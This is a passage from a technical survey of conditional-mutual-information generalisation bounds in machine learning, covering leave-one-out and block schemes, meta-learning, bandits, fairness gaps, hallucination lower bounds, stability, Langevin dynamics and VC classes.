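Haghifam and colleagues warn against leaving out the second term, because even a list of zeros can reveal information. In their example about thresholds, such a list rules out every candidate whose omission would have caused a mistake. But the second term is never larger than R, so the bound is at most 1 + 1/ln N times the true risk, or 11% above it for 10,000 examples. For the classifier that memorises coin-flip labels and outputs 0 elsewhere, the bound is 0.538 and the risk is 0.5.

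Like the exact bounds for pairs, this calculation starts from the error rate, so it can't explain it. Explaining the error rate requires a separate bound on the information, which Haghifam and colleagues give for a learner of VC classes.

The link with cross-validation has practical advantages. Every candidate can be a real example, and an analyst with n + 1 of them needs n + 1 training runs to go through all the selections, whereas pairs have 2ⁿ selections. For n = 20, that is 21 runs compared with about a million. The possible training sets also differ from each other by only one example, so a stable algorithm should return similar models for all of them. Rammal and colleagues express this as

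I(W; U | Z) ≤ −E_u ln E_{u′} exp(−D(P_u ‖ P_{u′})),

where P_u is the distribution of the model when candidate u is missing, and u and u′ are independent random indices. If a deterministic algorithm returns a different model each time, all divergences with u ≠ u′ are infinite and the right-hand side is just the cap, ln(n + 1). They therefore add Gaussian noise to the weights, which makes the divergence depend on the distance between the models. The resulting guarantee applies to the noisy model.

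### Leaving out m examples, in blocks

Lu and colleagues put both schemes into one family. They divide n + m candidates into k equal blocks, where k divides both n and m, and choose n/k training examples from each block without replacement. The selection variable Uᵢ is now the subset chosen from block i. The identity becomes

expected gap = E[(1/m) Σ_ghosts ℓ(W, Zⱼ) − (1/n) Σ_selected ℓ(W, Zⱼ)],

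and for losses in [0,1] the bound is

expected gap ≤ (1/k) Σᵢ √(C · k(n + m)/(2nm) · I(W; Uᵢ | block i)).

The correction factor C is close to 1 for large blocks and equals 2 for pairs. Particular choices of m and k give back the earlier bounds:

| Ghosts, m | Blocks, k | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| n | n | Pairs, one selection bit at a time |
| 1 | 1 | Leave-one-out |
| m → ∞ | 1 | The bound in terms of I(W; S) |
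| m → ∞ | n | The bound of Bu and colleagues, one training example at a time |

Lu and colleagues prove the limits, like the earlier one for larger pools, for algorithms that choose among finitely many models. Knowing the pool hardly helps an observer because each training example has so many alternatives.

Choosing half of 2n candidates without pairing them gives a generalisation bound of √(I/n) for large n, compared with √(2 CMI/n) for pairs, where I and CMI measure how much information the trained model contains about the selection. The constant is smaller without pairs because the gap between average training and test loss varies less in the worst case. However, there are more possible selections, so the model can contain more information about the selection. For a model that reveals its whole training set, the two effects cancel and both bounds are about 1.18.

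Coin flips are a useful test case. Let each example be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, let the model be the average of n flips, and let the loss be the squared difference. Lu and colleagues calculate a true gap of 2p(1 − p)/n. For 1,000 flips with p = 0.4, the gap is 0.00048 and the bounds are approximately as follows:

| Selection scheme | Information (nats) | Bound | Rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
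| Leave out 1 of 1,001 | 0.67 | 0.58 | Constant |
| Leave out 100 of 1,100 | 2.96 | 0.13 | Constant if m stays at 100 |
| Leave out 1,000 of 2,000 | 3.81 | 0.062 | √(ln n / n) if m = n |
| Leave out one from each of two blocks of 501 | 0.001 per block | 0.022 | 1/√n |
| Pairs, one at a time | 0.00025 per pair | 0.022 | 1/√n |
| No pool, whole training set | 4.16 | 0.046 | √(ln n / n) |
| No pool, one example at a time | 0.0005 per example | 0.016 | 1/√n |

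None of the bounds reaches the true rate of 1/n, but leave-one-out is the only standard scheme whose bound doesn't improve at all as n grows. If the model is the average of 1,000 out of 1,001 coin flips, an observer who knows all 1,001 can add them up and subtract 1,000 times the model to get the flip that was left out. The value of that flip gives 0.67 nats of information about which one was left out, however large n is.

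With two blocks, an observer who knows only one of them can't do this subtraction, because the unknown flips in the other block hide the missing value. Using two blocks lowers the bound from 0.58 to 0.022. In a simulation where the learner chose between two possible means for Gaussian data, the two-block version was the only conditional bound tighter than that of Bu and colleagues.

The observer can also know just one candidate, as in Dong and colleagues' refinement for pairs. The leave-one-out bound for the coin flips then falls to about 0.016. Lu and colleagues prove that the number of blocks then no longer matters if the algorithm ignores the order of its training examples, so an analyst only has to choose m. They know of no practical way to find the best m and k for bounds that condition on whole blocks.

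### Two levels of selection for meta-learning

A meta-learner trains on several related tasks and returns settings, such as initial weights, that help an ordinary learner with a new task. It can overfit both to the examples in each task and to the set of tasks. *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning* (Rezazadeh, Jose and colleagues, 2020) therefore draws 2N tasks with 2M examples each, and selects N of the tasks and M of the examples in each task. Tasks and examples are both arranged in pairs, and task bits and example bits determine which member of each pair is selected.

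On every task, including the ghost tasks, the ordinary learner trains on the selected examples using the meta-learner's settings. Let L(a, b) be the average loss on tasks of kind a and examples of kind b. Then

expected gap = E[L(ghost tasks, ghost examples) − L(ghost tasks, training examples)]
+ E[L(ghost tasks, training examples) − L(training tasks, training examples)].

The top line is the gap within a new task, and the bottom line is the effect of moving to new tasks. *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (2022) bounds the two differences separately and adds the results. For losses in [0,1], applying the square-root argument at each level gives a bound of the form

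√(2 I_examples / M) + √(2 I_tasks / N),

where I_examples is the information about the example bits of one task and I_tasks is the information about the task bits. With 100 tasks of 20 examples, 0.1 nats about each task's examples and 1 nat about the tasks, the bound is 0.1 + 0.14 = 0.24.

*A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) omits the intermediate term L(ghost tasks, training examples) and uses the joint information about both kinds of bits. Its tightest version considers one task and one example at a time, so the comparison involves four losses and two bits. The usual argument then gives a bound of √(2I) for each combination.

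More examples per task can't make up for too few tasks. Suppose a meta-learner stores a list of its training tasks and returns settings that work perfectly on those tasks and fail on all others. The gap is 1 and the information about the task bits is N ln 2, however many examples M each task has.

### Data that arrive one round at a time

The sequential construction of Futami and Fujisawa, described earlier, conditions round t only on the learner's history H_{t−1} and the current pair (Z_{t,0}, Z_{t,1}). A new selection bit Uₜ picks the candidate that the learner observes, and the updated model Wₜ can depend on the pair only through that observation. If the two candidates are exchangeable given the history, the signed difference becomes

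sequential gap = (2/n) Σₜ E[(2Uₜ − 1) ℓ(Wₜ, Z_{t,0})],

and the bound is

|sequential gap| ≤ (2/n) Σₜ √(2 I(ℓ(Wₜ, Z_{t,0}); Uₜ | H_{t−1}, Z_{t,0}, Z_{t,1})).

If the candidates are not exchangeable, a version that keeps both losses still bounds the difference between training and ghost losses.

The model in this formula has already been trained on the observation from round t. If the loss used the previous model W_{t−1} instead, the history and the pair would determine the loss, so the information would be zero and there would be no gap. This is why testing a model on each new example before training on it gives an unbiased estimate of its risk.

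The contents of a pair depend on the problem. In active learning, the learner sees inputs and chooses which labels to request, so each candidate needs its own coin flip to determine whether its label is visible. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. Each candidate therefore consists of an action and its reward, and both actions in a pair come from the learner's current policy.

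For bandits in which one action is better than the others by a fixed margin, Futami and Fujisawa bound the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Apart from logarithmic and margin-dependent factors, the bound grows like the square root of the number of rounds. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for bandits grow faster, but the new one requires tuning the algorithm with knowledge of the margin.

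### Fairness measures that compare groups

Some losses are not averages over individual examples. *Demographic parity* requires a model's average output to be the same for two groups, such as men and women. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure departures from it on a dataset S by

D(w, S) = |Σ_{group 0} f(w, xᵢ)/(n₀ + 2) − Σ_{group 1} f(w, xᵢ)/(n₁ + 2)|,

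where f is the model's output between 0 and 1, n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and the 2s prevent division by zero. A model can look fair on its training set and be less fair on new data. In tests on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, ordinary training and three fairness methods all had such a gap, especially with few examples. Some of the fairness methods doubled it.

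A comparison between groups needs more than one example, so Laakom and colleagues take m ≥ 2 pairs together. The selection variable R consists of their m bits, and D(W, ghosts) − D(W, selected) replaces the difference of losses. For a given supersample, the bound is

√((m/2) · E[h²] · I(W; R)),

where h is the sum of 1/(size + 2) over the two groups among the selected examples and the two among the ghosts. They then average over supersamples and subsets. With 1,000 pairs taken together, a 90–10 split between the groups makes the bound nearly three times as large as an even split, for the same information.

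The formula is easiest to justify for m = n, where the difference is the fairness gap. For smaller subsets, the difference may not equal the gap. For example, a training set whose outputs are 0 and 1 in each group has no disparity overall, but many of its two-example subsets do.

To make the information easier to estimate, Laakom and colleagues reduce the m bits to one. They fix which of the other bits agree with the first bit, R₁. Only two selections are then possible, and each one's training examples are the other's ghosts. Let Δ be the disparity on the candidates selected when R₁ = 1 minus the disparity on those selected when R₁ = 0. For m = n,

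fairness gap = E[(−1)^{R₁} Δ],

and the usual argument gives |fairness gap| ≤ √(2 I(Δ; R₁)).

The published theorem has the factor (m/2) E[h²] here instead of 2, which cannot be right for m = n. One bit carries at most ln 2 nats, so with 1,000 pairs and balanced groups, the formula would limit every model's fairness gap to about 0.15. But a model could memorise its training inputs, output 0 on each of them, and output the person's group (0 or 1) on every other input. Its disparity would be 0 on the training set and close to 1 on new data. The published bound followed the measured gap in the COMPAS experiments, but those networks were not designed to break the bound as this model is.

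Because the bound depends on group sizes, Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS examples and gender as the group, this reduced the disparity on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one fairness method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third. These figures measure the disparity on test data rather than the gap, so they support balancing more directly than they support the bound.

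### Selecting which claims are true

In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use selection to study hallucination, where language models make plausible but false statements. They start with a fixed list of N plausible claims, choose n of them uniformly at random without replacement, and declare those true and the rest false. The model trains on all n true claims. Selection therefore determines which claims are true as well as which are in the training set, so an unselected claim is false, rather than a new example from the same distribution.

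The model gives every claim a score and accepts those above a threshold. Let α be the fraction of true claims it accepts and β the fraction of false claims it accepts. Xu and colleagues call β the hallucination rate. A generalisation bound gets weaker as the model holds more information about the selection. Here, though, the model needs that information to tell true claims from false ones, because the truth is random and follows no rule.

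If the scores carry at most R nats per true claim about the selection, and true claims are a vanishing fraction of the list, then

β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α))/α),

where h is the entropy of a coin. When the model accepts every true claim, this becomes β ≥ e^{−R}. A counting argument explains this case. The accepted claims make up a fraction β of the list, and the true claims are somewhere among them. Narrowing the possibilities for each true claim from the whole list to that fraction takes ln(1/β) nats.

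A hallucination rate of 1% therefore requires at least 4.6 nats per fact. Even a 1% rate may be too high in practice. With a million false claims and 1,000 true ones, it would mean accepting 10,000 false claims, ten times the number of true ones. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false claims accepted but also rejects true ones. With 4.6 nats per fact and a recall of 90%, β is at least about 0.4%.

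Real knowledge also has structure that a model can learn. Xu and colleagues represent it with rules Θ and *atomic facts* B, which the rules cannot supply. Together these generate all the true facts Z̃, including ones derived by applying a rule to atomic facts. A separate random selection K then determines which true facts appear in the training set S. The information in the model splits into three parts:

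I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z̃).

The three quantities measure information about the rules, about the atomic facts, and about the choice of training examples. Only the third is a CMI in the earlier sense, and it bounds the generalisation gap. A small gap therefore does not show that the model has stored the atomic facts.

If a model's total capacity is limited, rules and facts compete for it. Suppose a model can hold 10,000 nats and has to accept all of 2,000 atomic facts, which are a tiny fraction of the possible claims. If all the capacity goes to these facts, the hallucination rate is at least 0.7%. If the rules take up 1,000 nats, that minimum rises to 1.1%.

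Xu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial facts about relations between entities. They set the threshold low enough to accept every true fact. With the number of training facts fixed, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 caused more false atomic claims to score above the threshold. Larger models reduced the problem. The experiments did not measure the three information terms, so they support the predicted competition only qualitatively.

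## Bounding the information for compression, private, stable and noisy algorithms

Computing CMI exactly would require averaging over 2ⁿ possible training sets for every supersample, so analysts instead bound it using a property of the algorithm. They first check whether a few training examples determine the model, because the resulting bounds are small and hold for every supersample. If every example has some influence, they look for randomness that hides the effect of any single example. A deterministic algorithm that uses every example, such as the sample mean, often has the maximum CMI of n ln 2. In that case, analysts have to bound the information in the losses or study a noisy copy of the algorithm.

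### Counting the possible outputs

If, for every supersample, a deterministic algorithm can return at most N different models from the 2ⁿ possible training sets, then the entropy of the model given the supersample is at most ln N, and so is the CMI. The same bound holds for a randomised algorithm if at most N models are possible for each random seed. The seed is independent of the selection bits, so conditioning on it cannot reduce the information that the model gives about them.

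The number N can be small even when the algorithm chooses from infinitely many models. The next section uses this for algorithms that pick a model with the lowest training error from a class of finite VC dimension (empirical risk minimisers).

Counting treats all N models as equally likely, so its bound can be loose. Steinke and Zakynthinou give the example of parity functions, where the label indicates whether an odd number of bits in a secret subset of the d input bits equal 1. There are 2ᵈ parity functions, so for d = 20 counting gives a bound of 13.9 nats. But if the inputs are uniformly random, n = 40 examples almost always rule out every function except the correct one. The probability that they don't is below 2^{d−n} = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The entropy of the output, and therefore the CMI, is less than 0.00003 nats. For general d and n, the CMI is at most of order n2^{d−n},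 so it falls towards zero as n grows.

### Compression to a few examples

A *compression scheme* of size k uses all n training examples to select k of them, then builds the model from those k alone. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986.

Given a supersample, the k selected examples form one of at most (2n)ᵏ ordered lists. The list determines the model, so

CMI ≤ k ln(2n).

For k = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 99 nats, and the square-root bound limits the expected gap to 0.141. If the training error is zero, the bound with constants 2 and 3 limits the expected population risk to 0.030, and the sharper bound CMI/(n ln 2) limits it to 0.014. When the second step ignores the order of the selected examples, dividing the count by 10! lowers the CMI bound to 84 nats.

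The ln n factor in the CMI bound cannot be removed for all compression schemes. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* notes that some schemes have zero training error but a population risk of order k ln(n)/n on some distributions. With zero training error, the population risk is at most CMI/(n ln 2), so the CMI of these schemes on those distributions must be at least of order k ln n.

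The logarithm does disappear for *stable* compression schemes, in which deleting any examples outside the selected k leaves the model unchanged. The standard example is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the hyperplane that leaves the widest margin between them. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 examples, the support vectors, determine this hyperplane, and deleting any of the others does not move it. The same paper proves that if some classifier in the class labels the data perfectly, a stable scheme satisfies

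CMI ≤ 2k ln 2.

The proof considers one bit at a time and gives the observer all the others:

1. The CMI is n ln 2 minus the observer's remaining uncertainty about the bits, H(U | W, Z). By the chain rule, this uncertainty is at least the sum of the uncertainties about each bit when all the other bits are known.
2. With the other bits known, only two training sets are possible, and they differ in one example. If both give the same model, the model reveals nothing about bit i and the uncertainty about it remains ln 2. The CMI is therefore at most ln 2 times the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that the two training sets give different models.
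3. Combine the two training sets into a pool of n + 1 examples and apply the compression scheme to the pool. If it selects neither candidate from pair i, stability means that deleting either one leaves the model unchanged. Both training sets then give the pool's model.
4. All n + 1 examples are equally likely to be among the k selected, so the scheme selects at least one of the two candidates with probability at most 2k/(n + 1). Adding this over n pairs gives less than 2k, and multiplying by ln 2 gives the result.

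For k = 10, the CMI is at most 13.9 nats for any number of training examples. With n = 10,000, the bound on expected population risk is 2k/n = 0.002, seven times lower than the bound without stability. For support vector machines on separable data, the bound is 2(d + 1)/n, which no linear classifier can improve on by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The threshold learner from earlier, which returns the smallest training point with label 1, is a stable scheme of size 1, so the general theorem bounds its CMI by 2 ln 2. This matches the separate calculation.

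### Private algorithms and small changes in the output distribution

The first two steps of this proof also work for randomised algorithms. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the output model when bit i is 0 and 1, given the supersample and all other bits. The CMI is at most the sum, over all pairs, of the information that distinguishes P₀ from P₁. The CMI is therefore small if replacing one training example hardly changes the distribution of the output model.

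*Differential privacy* is the best-known condition of this kind. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that such an algorithm has

CMI ≤ ε²n/2.

An algorithm with privacy parameter ε has a CMI of at most ε²n/2 nats on n examples. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the CMI is at most 50 nats and the expected generalisation gap is at most 0.1. The bound on the gap is ε for any n.

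A direct argument gives a smaller constant. Before seeing the model, the observer has even odds on bit i. Seeing the model multiplies these odds by a factor between e^{−ε} and e^ε, so the observer's probability for either value stays between 1/(1 + e^ε) and e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The information about the bit is then at most ln 2 − h(1/(1 + e^ε)) ≤ ε²/8, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This lowers the bound on the CMI to 12.5 nats and the bound on the gap to 0.05. The replace-one identity from stability theory also gives 0.05, so using CMI loosens the bound very little here.

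*KL stability* requires the KL divergence between the two output distributions to be at most κ. It suits algorithms that add Gaussian noise. The information about bit i is the average divergence of P₀ and P₁ from their midpoint. Measuring from P₁ instead cannot lower this average and gives ½D(P₀‖P₁), so the CMI is at most κn/2. Steinke and Zakynthinou state κn. For example, an algorithm might output the mean of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.01. Replacing one number moves the mean by at most 0.0001, so κ is 0.00005 and the CMI is at most 0.25 nats. Without noise, the CMI would be 6,931 nats for continuous data. The noise reduces accuracy, since it is at least twice the mean's own sampling error.

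A weaker condition is enough. An algorithm is *δ-TV stable* if replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ, the total variation distance. P₀ and P₁ then share a common part with probability 1 − δ. Suppose the observer learns whether the output came from the common part. If it did, it reveals nothing about the bit, and if it didn't, it reveals at most ln 2 nats. Adding up over the pairs gives

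CMI ≤ δn ln 2,

slightly below the limit of δn that Steinke and Zakynthinou prove.

An algorithm that publishes one training point, chosen at random, shows how TV stability differs from the other conditions. Replacing one example affects the output only if the algorithm publishes that example, so δ = 1/n and the CMI is at most ln 2. For continuous data I(W; S) is infinite, as it was for the algorithm that returns its first training example. The algorithm is also neither differentially private nor KL stable, because it might publish the replaced point with one training set but never would with the other, which makes the ratio of probabilities unbounded. Of the stability conditions that Steinke and Zakynthinou consider for CMI, TV stability is the only one that does not also bound I(W; S).

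TV stability also covers *approximate* differential privacy, which allows small violations of the factor e^ε, but the resulting CMI bound on the gap can be loose. With ε = 0.1 and negligible violations, the stability parameter δ is about 0.05. For 10,000 examples, the CMI bound is then about 350 nats, and the square-root bound on the gap is 0.26. The replace-one identity gives 0.05 directly, so it is the better choice when only the expected gap of a TV-stable algorithm is needed. The CMI bound is still useful for the squared gap, or for statistics such as the area under the ROC curve.

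Which bound is used matters if the analyst reuses the data. Counting and compression bounds hold for any distribution of the selection bits, so they also limit universal CMI, which adds up over adaptive analyses. The privacy bound requires fair, independent bits. For universal CMI, Steinke and Zakynthinou can prove only εn, which is 1,000 nats instead of 50 in the earlier example. They sketch why a much better bound is impossible in general. If the bits form a codeword from an error-correcting code, a private algorithm can combine weak evidence about many bits to identify the whole codeword. Private algorithms don't need universal CMI, however, because their privacy parameters also add up over adaptive analyses. Two 0.1-private analyses are together 0.2-private, even if the second uses the result of the first, and the CMI bound applies to the combination.

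### Uniform stability and noisy losses

Uniform stability limits the change in the loss, but not how recognisable the change in the weights is. The sample mean, for example, is stable but has the maximum CMI, so uniform stability alone cannot bound the CMI of the weights.

The losses themselves may be just as revealing, because a change in the tenth decimal place is enough to identify a bit. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore add independent normal noise with variance σ² to the loss on every candidate. The noise exists only in the proof and averages to zero, so it leaves the expected gap unchanged. Let γ be the largest change in any loss when one training example is replaced. The evaluated CMI of the noisy losses is then at most

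γ²n²/(2σ²).

For a fixed supersample, the proof compares the 2n noisy losses with a normal distribution centred on their averages over all selections. The KL divergence is the sum of the squared deviations from those averages, divided by 2σ². Each loss is a function of n independent bits, and flipping one bit changes it by at most γ. The Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds a function's variance by the effects of resampling one input at a time, shows that the variance of each loss is at most γ²n/2. Multiplying by 2n, the number of losses, and dividing by 2σ² gives the result.

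With γ = 0.0005, n = 10,000 and σ = 1, the evaluated CMI is at most 12.5 nats. But noisy losses can leave the interval from 0 to 1, so the square-root bound needs an extra factor of √(1 + 2σ²). It becomes

expected gap ≤ γ√(n(2 + 1/σ²)),

which is 0.087 for these values and at least 0.071 for any amount of noise. The replace-one identity gives γ = 0.0005. Steinke and Zakynthinou also conclude that their method is not tight. They derive a squared gap of order γ + 1/n, compared with the known γ² + 1/n, although their sketch applies a theorem for losses in [0,1] to the noisy losses without the extra factor. They suggest analysing specific algorithms instead of looking for a general conversion from uniform stability.

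### Langevin dynamics and an observer who watches training

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with noise. Each step is

W_{t+1} = W_t − η_t G_t + √(2η_t/β_t) ξ_t,

where G_t is the average gradient over the training set, η_t the step size and ξ_t a vector of independent standard normal numbers. A larger β_t means less noise. Haghifam and colleagues bound the gap by letting an observer watch the path of the weights and try to predict every step. Their derivation also considers one pair at a time:

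1. Choose a pair i at random and give the observer the supersample and all the other bits. The observer can calculate the gradients of n − 1 training examples and doesn't know which of two candidates supplies the last one. Let ζ_t be the difference between the two candidates' gradients.
2. Before each step, the observer assigns a probability a_t to Uᵢ = 1, based on the path so far, and predicts the step by averaging the two possible gradients with these weights. The prediction is off by (η_t/n)(Uᵢ − a_t)ζ_t.
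3. The real step and the predicted one have normal noise of the same variance, 2η_t/β_t. Their KL divergence is the squared prediction error divided by twice this variance, β_tη_t(Uᵢ − a_t)²‖ζ_t‖²/(4n²).
4. By the chain rule, the divergences of the separate steps add up to the divergence for the whole path. This total is at least the divergence for the final weights alone. The square-root bound for a single pair then gives

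expected gap ≤ (1/(√2 n)) E √(Σ_t β_tη_t E′[(Uᵢ − a_t)²‖ζ_t‖²]).

The inner average E′ is over the unknown bit and the training noise, and the outer average is over the supersample, the choice of pair and the other bits.

The observer starts with a₀ = ½. After each step, it checks which candidate's gradient better explains how the weights moved and shifts probability towards that candidate. Earlier bounds used predictions that depended only on the current weights, so every step added to the penalty even if the path had already made the correct candidate obvious.

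Suppose that β_tη_t‖ζ_t‖²/(4n²) is 0.01 at every step. An observer who always assigns probability ½ adds 0.0025 nats per step, and the bound reaches 1 after 200 steps. If the observer updates the probabilities correctly and the steps are small, the divergences add up to the path's information about a single bit, which is at most ln 2 nats, so the bound never exceeds about 1.18, however long training lasts. A large difference between the gradients raises the bound at first, but it also helps the observer identify the training example sooner.

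The bound doesn't require smooth losses or limits on the step size. If the gradients have length at most L, an observer who always guesses ½ gives a bound of L√(Σ_t β_tη_t)/(√2 n), which is half of an earlier bound by Li, Luo and Qiao. The 2019 bound of Negrea and colleagues is smaller than this by a factor of about √2, so the new method needs better guesses to match it.

Haghifam and colleagues tested it on small networks with 20,000 training images (15,000 for CIFAR-10). MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST items of clothing and CIFAR-10 colour photographs. The table gives error rates and bounds at the end of training, in per cent:

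| | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Measured gap | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 32.9 |
| Bound of Li, Luo and Qiao | 600 | 245 | 599 | 20,754 |
| Bound of Negrea and colleagues | 68 | 21 | 83 | 4,113 |
| Bound with the observer | 45 | 17 | 48 | 72 |
| The same, with a tuned guessing rule | 39 | 13 | 41 | 63 |

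The improvement is largest on CIFAR-10, where the network overfits most. After about 600 of the 2,300 steps, the observer has almost certainly identified the right candidate and the bound stops growing. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the observer does only slightly better than chance, so the bound stays close to that of Negrea and colleagues.

All the new bounds are non-vacuous, but they are much less accurate when the gap is small. The tuned bound is about twice the measured gap on CIFAR-10 and 44 times the gap for the fully connected network. The bounds also depend on the added noise, because less noise on the same path makes β_t larger and increases the penalty for each wrong prediction.

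### Flat minima and ordinary gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks, calculates each step from a small random batch of examples and adds no Gaussian noise. An analyst can still add noise to the weights in the analysis, bound the information in the noisy weights and add a penalty for the noise's effect on the loss. Neu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021. The penalty is small if the loss surface is flat around the final weights, because small changes to the weights then hardly affect the loss.

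Flatness seems to affect generalisation in practice, but earlier bounds capture it poorly. In the experiments in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), smaller batches led to flatter minima and smaller generalisation gaps, while a 2022 bound by Wang and Mao increased. The derivation of that bound adds the same amount of noise to the weights in every direction, although the loss of a trained network is typically steep in a few directions and flat in most.

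Peng and colleagues shift the weights before adding noise. The shift G can depend on everything that happened in training, including the data and the final weights. Let D be the total movement of the weights during training and s² the variance of the noise. For losses in [0,1], their bound then has the form

expected gap ≤ √(E‖D − E[D] + G‖² / (4ns²)) + penalty.

The penalty is the average change in training loss caused by the shift and the noise, minus the corresponding change in population loss. A good shift lowers the first term by moving the weights towards their average over training runs, and keeps the penalty small by moving them mainly along flat directions. Approximating the loss by its slope and curvature gives a formula for such a shift. According to this formula, SGD generalises better if its final weights vary between runs mostly in directions where the loss is flat.

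The bound followed the measured gap as the batch size and learning rate changed in tests with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, and was only a few percentage points too high. However, the closest results used a setting that puts extreme weight on removing differences between runs. In the limit, G = E[D] − D and the shifted model is the same for every training set. The first term is then zero and the shifted model has no gap. Apart from the noise, the penalty equals the gap of the original model, so the bound is exact for any algorithm. Close agreement in this setting mainly tests the approximation of the loss and is weak evidence that flatness explains generalisation.

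Peng and colleagues report that the penalty makes up most of the bound and the information term almost vanishes. They consider the dependence on population gradients the main limitation. In their experiments, they estimated these gradients from validation data, which an analyst could also use to estimate the generalisation gap directly.

They also give a supersample version, in which the shift may depend on all the candidates and the selection bits. As printed, this version measures the penalty on new data, and it fails for the classifier that memorises coin-flip labels. The shift can turn this classifier into one that memorises all 2n candidates, which has a CMI of zero. The training error stays at 0 and the error on new data stays at ½, so the penalty is zero and the formula gives a gap of zero, although the true gap is ½.

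Measuring the penalty on the ghost samples corrects the bound, because the original classifier did not train on them. In the example, the shift lowers the ghost error from ½ to 0, and the penalty becomes ½. For losses in [0,1], the corrected bound is √(2 I(W̃; U | Z)/n) plus this penalty, where W̃ is the shifted and noisy model.

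## Classes of finite VC dimension and the logarithmic factor

Suppose some classifier in a class of VC dimension d makes no errors on the data distribution. The best expected error a learner can guarantee from n examples is then of order d/n. It can't be lower because the data might be concentrated on d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, with probability 1/n on each of d − 1 inputs and the rest on the last one. If the labels are coin flips, each rare input is missing from the training set with probability about 0.37, and the learner then gets its label wrong half the time. The expected error is about 0.18(d − 1)/n.

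In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a learner with an error of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the sample size. The first CMI bounds were weaker by a logarithmic factor, at order d ln(n)/n. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Open Problem*, asked whether every class of finite VC dimension has a learner that reveals little information and still matches the classical generalisation guarantees. A 2026 answer removes the logarithm for evaluated CMI, the information in the model's losses, but not for CMI itself.

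### Counting the outputs of an empirical risk minimiser

An *empirical risk minimiser* returns a member of the class with the lowest training error. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that every class of VC dimension d has a minimiser with

CMI ≤ d ln n + 2.

This holds for every data distribution, even if no classifier in the class is perfect.

The proof fixes a supersample and counts the classifiers that the learner could return. The class may contain infinitely many classifiers that agree on all 2n candidates and differ elsewhere, so the learner must not use more than one classifier for each labeling of the candidates. A property called *global consistency* guarantees this. Suppose the learner returns h, and someone relabels the training inputs with h's own predictions and adds any number of further inputs, also labelled by h. A globally consistent learner must return h again. The count then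 takes three steps:

1. Suppose the learner returns h for some selection of training examples. Relabel those examples with h and add all the ghosts, also labelled by h. The learner still returns h.
2. The labels that h gives to the 2n candidates therefore determine h. Two possible outputs with the same labels on the candidates must be the same classifier.
3. The number of possible outputs is at most the number of labelings, which the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits to C(2n, 0) + … + C(2n, d) ≤ e²nᵈ. The logarithm of this number is d ln n + 2.

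Such a minimiser can be constructed from a fixed order on the class in which every non-empty collection has a first member. When several classifiers share the lowest training error, the rule returns the first. Suppose it returns h for the original data and g for the enlarged data labelled by h. Since h makes no mistakes on the enlarged data, neither does g, and g cannot come after h. But g and h also agree on the original inputs, so they have the same error on the original data, and h cannot come after g. They are therefore the same classifier. On a computer, the order can be the alphabetical order of the classifiers' binary codes. For an arbitrary infinite class, the existence of such an order depends on the axiom of choice.

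For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the CMI is at most 94 nats and the expected gap at most 0.137. If the training error is zero, the bound with constants 2 and 3 limits the expected error to 0.028, and the sharper bound CMI/(n ln 2) limits it to 0.014. The optimal order, d/n, is 0.001. Summing the binomial coefficients exactly only reduces the CMI bound from 94 nats to 84, so most of the difference from the optimal order comes from the factor ln n.

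The same logarithmic factor appears when no classifier in the class is perfect. The best possible bound on the gap is then of order √(d/n). Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, point out that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues removed the factor in this case with *chaining*, which measures the information in a series of finer and finer approximations to the output.

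### Hiding the training set in a threshold

Some minimisers have a high CMI. Suppose a learner for thresholds is given a training set whose largest 0-labelled point is 0.4130 and whose smallest 1-labelled point is 0.4171. Every cut-off between these points gives zero training error, so the learner could return 0.415 followed by the digits of all its training examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that such a learner has nearly the maximum CMI of n ln 2, even though thresholds have VC dimension 1. It is not globally consistent, because adding examples changes the digits.

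Global consistency is sufficient for a low CMI but not necessary. A learner that returns the midpoint between two training examples, here 0.41505, is not globally consistent, because a new example between them would move the midpoint. But deleting any of the other training examples leaves the midpoint unchanged, so the learner is a stable compression scheme of size 2 and its CMI is at most 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.8 nats.

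The hidden digits have almost no effect on predictions. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* proves that any learner whose outputs come from a class of VC dimension d has an evaluated CMI of order d log n, however it breaks ties. The 0–1 losses on the candidates depend only on how the classifier labels them, so the same count applies. This result requires the outputs to stay in such a class. For example, if the true threshold is ½, a learner that memorises its training labels and answers 1 everywhere else makes no training errors, but its evaluated CMI grows in proportion to n.

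### The conjecture, and why proper learners cannot satisfy it

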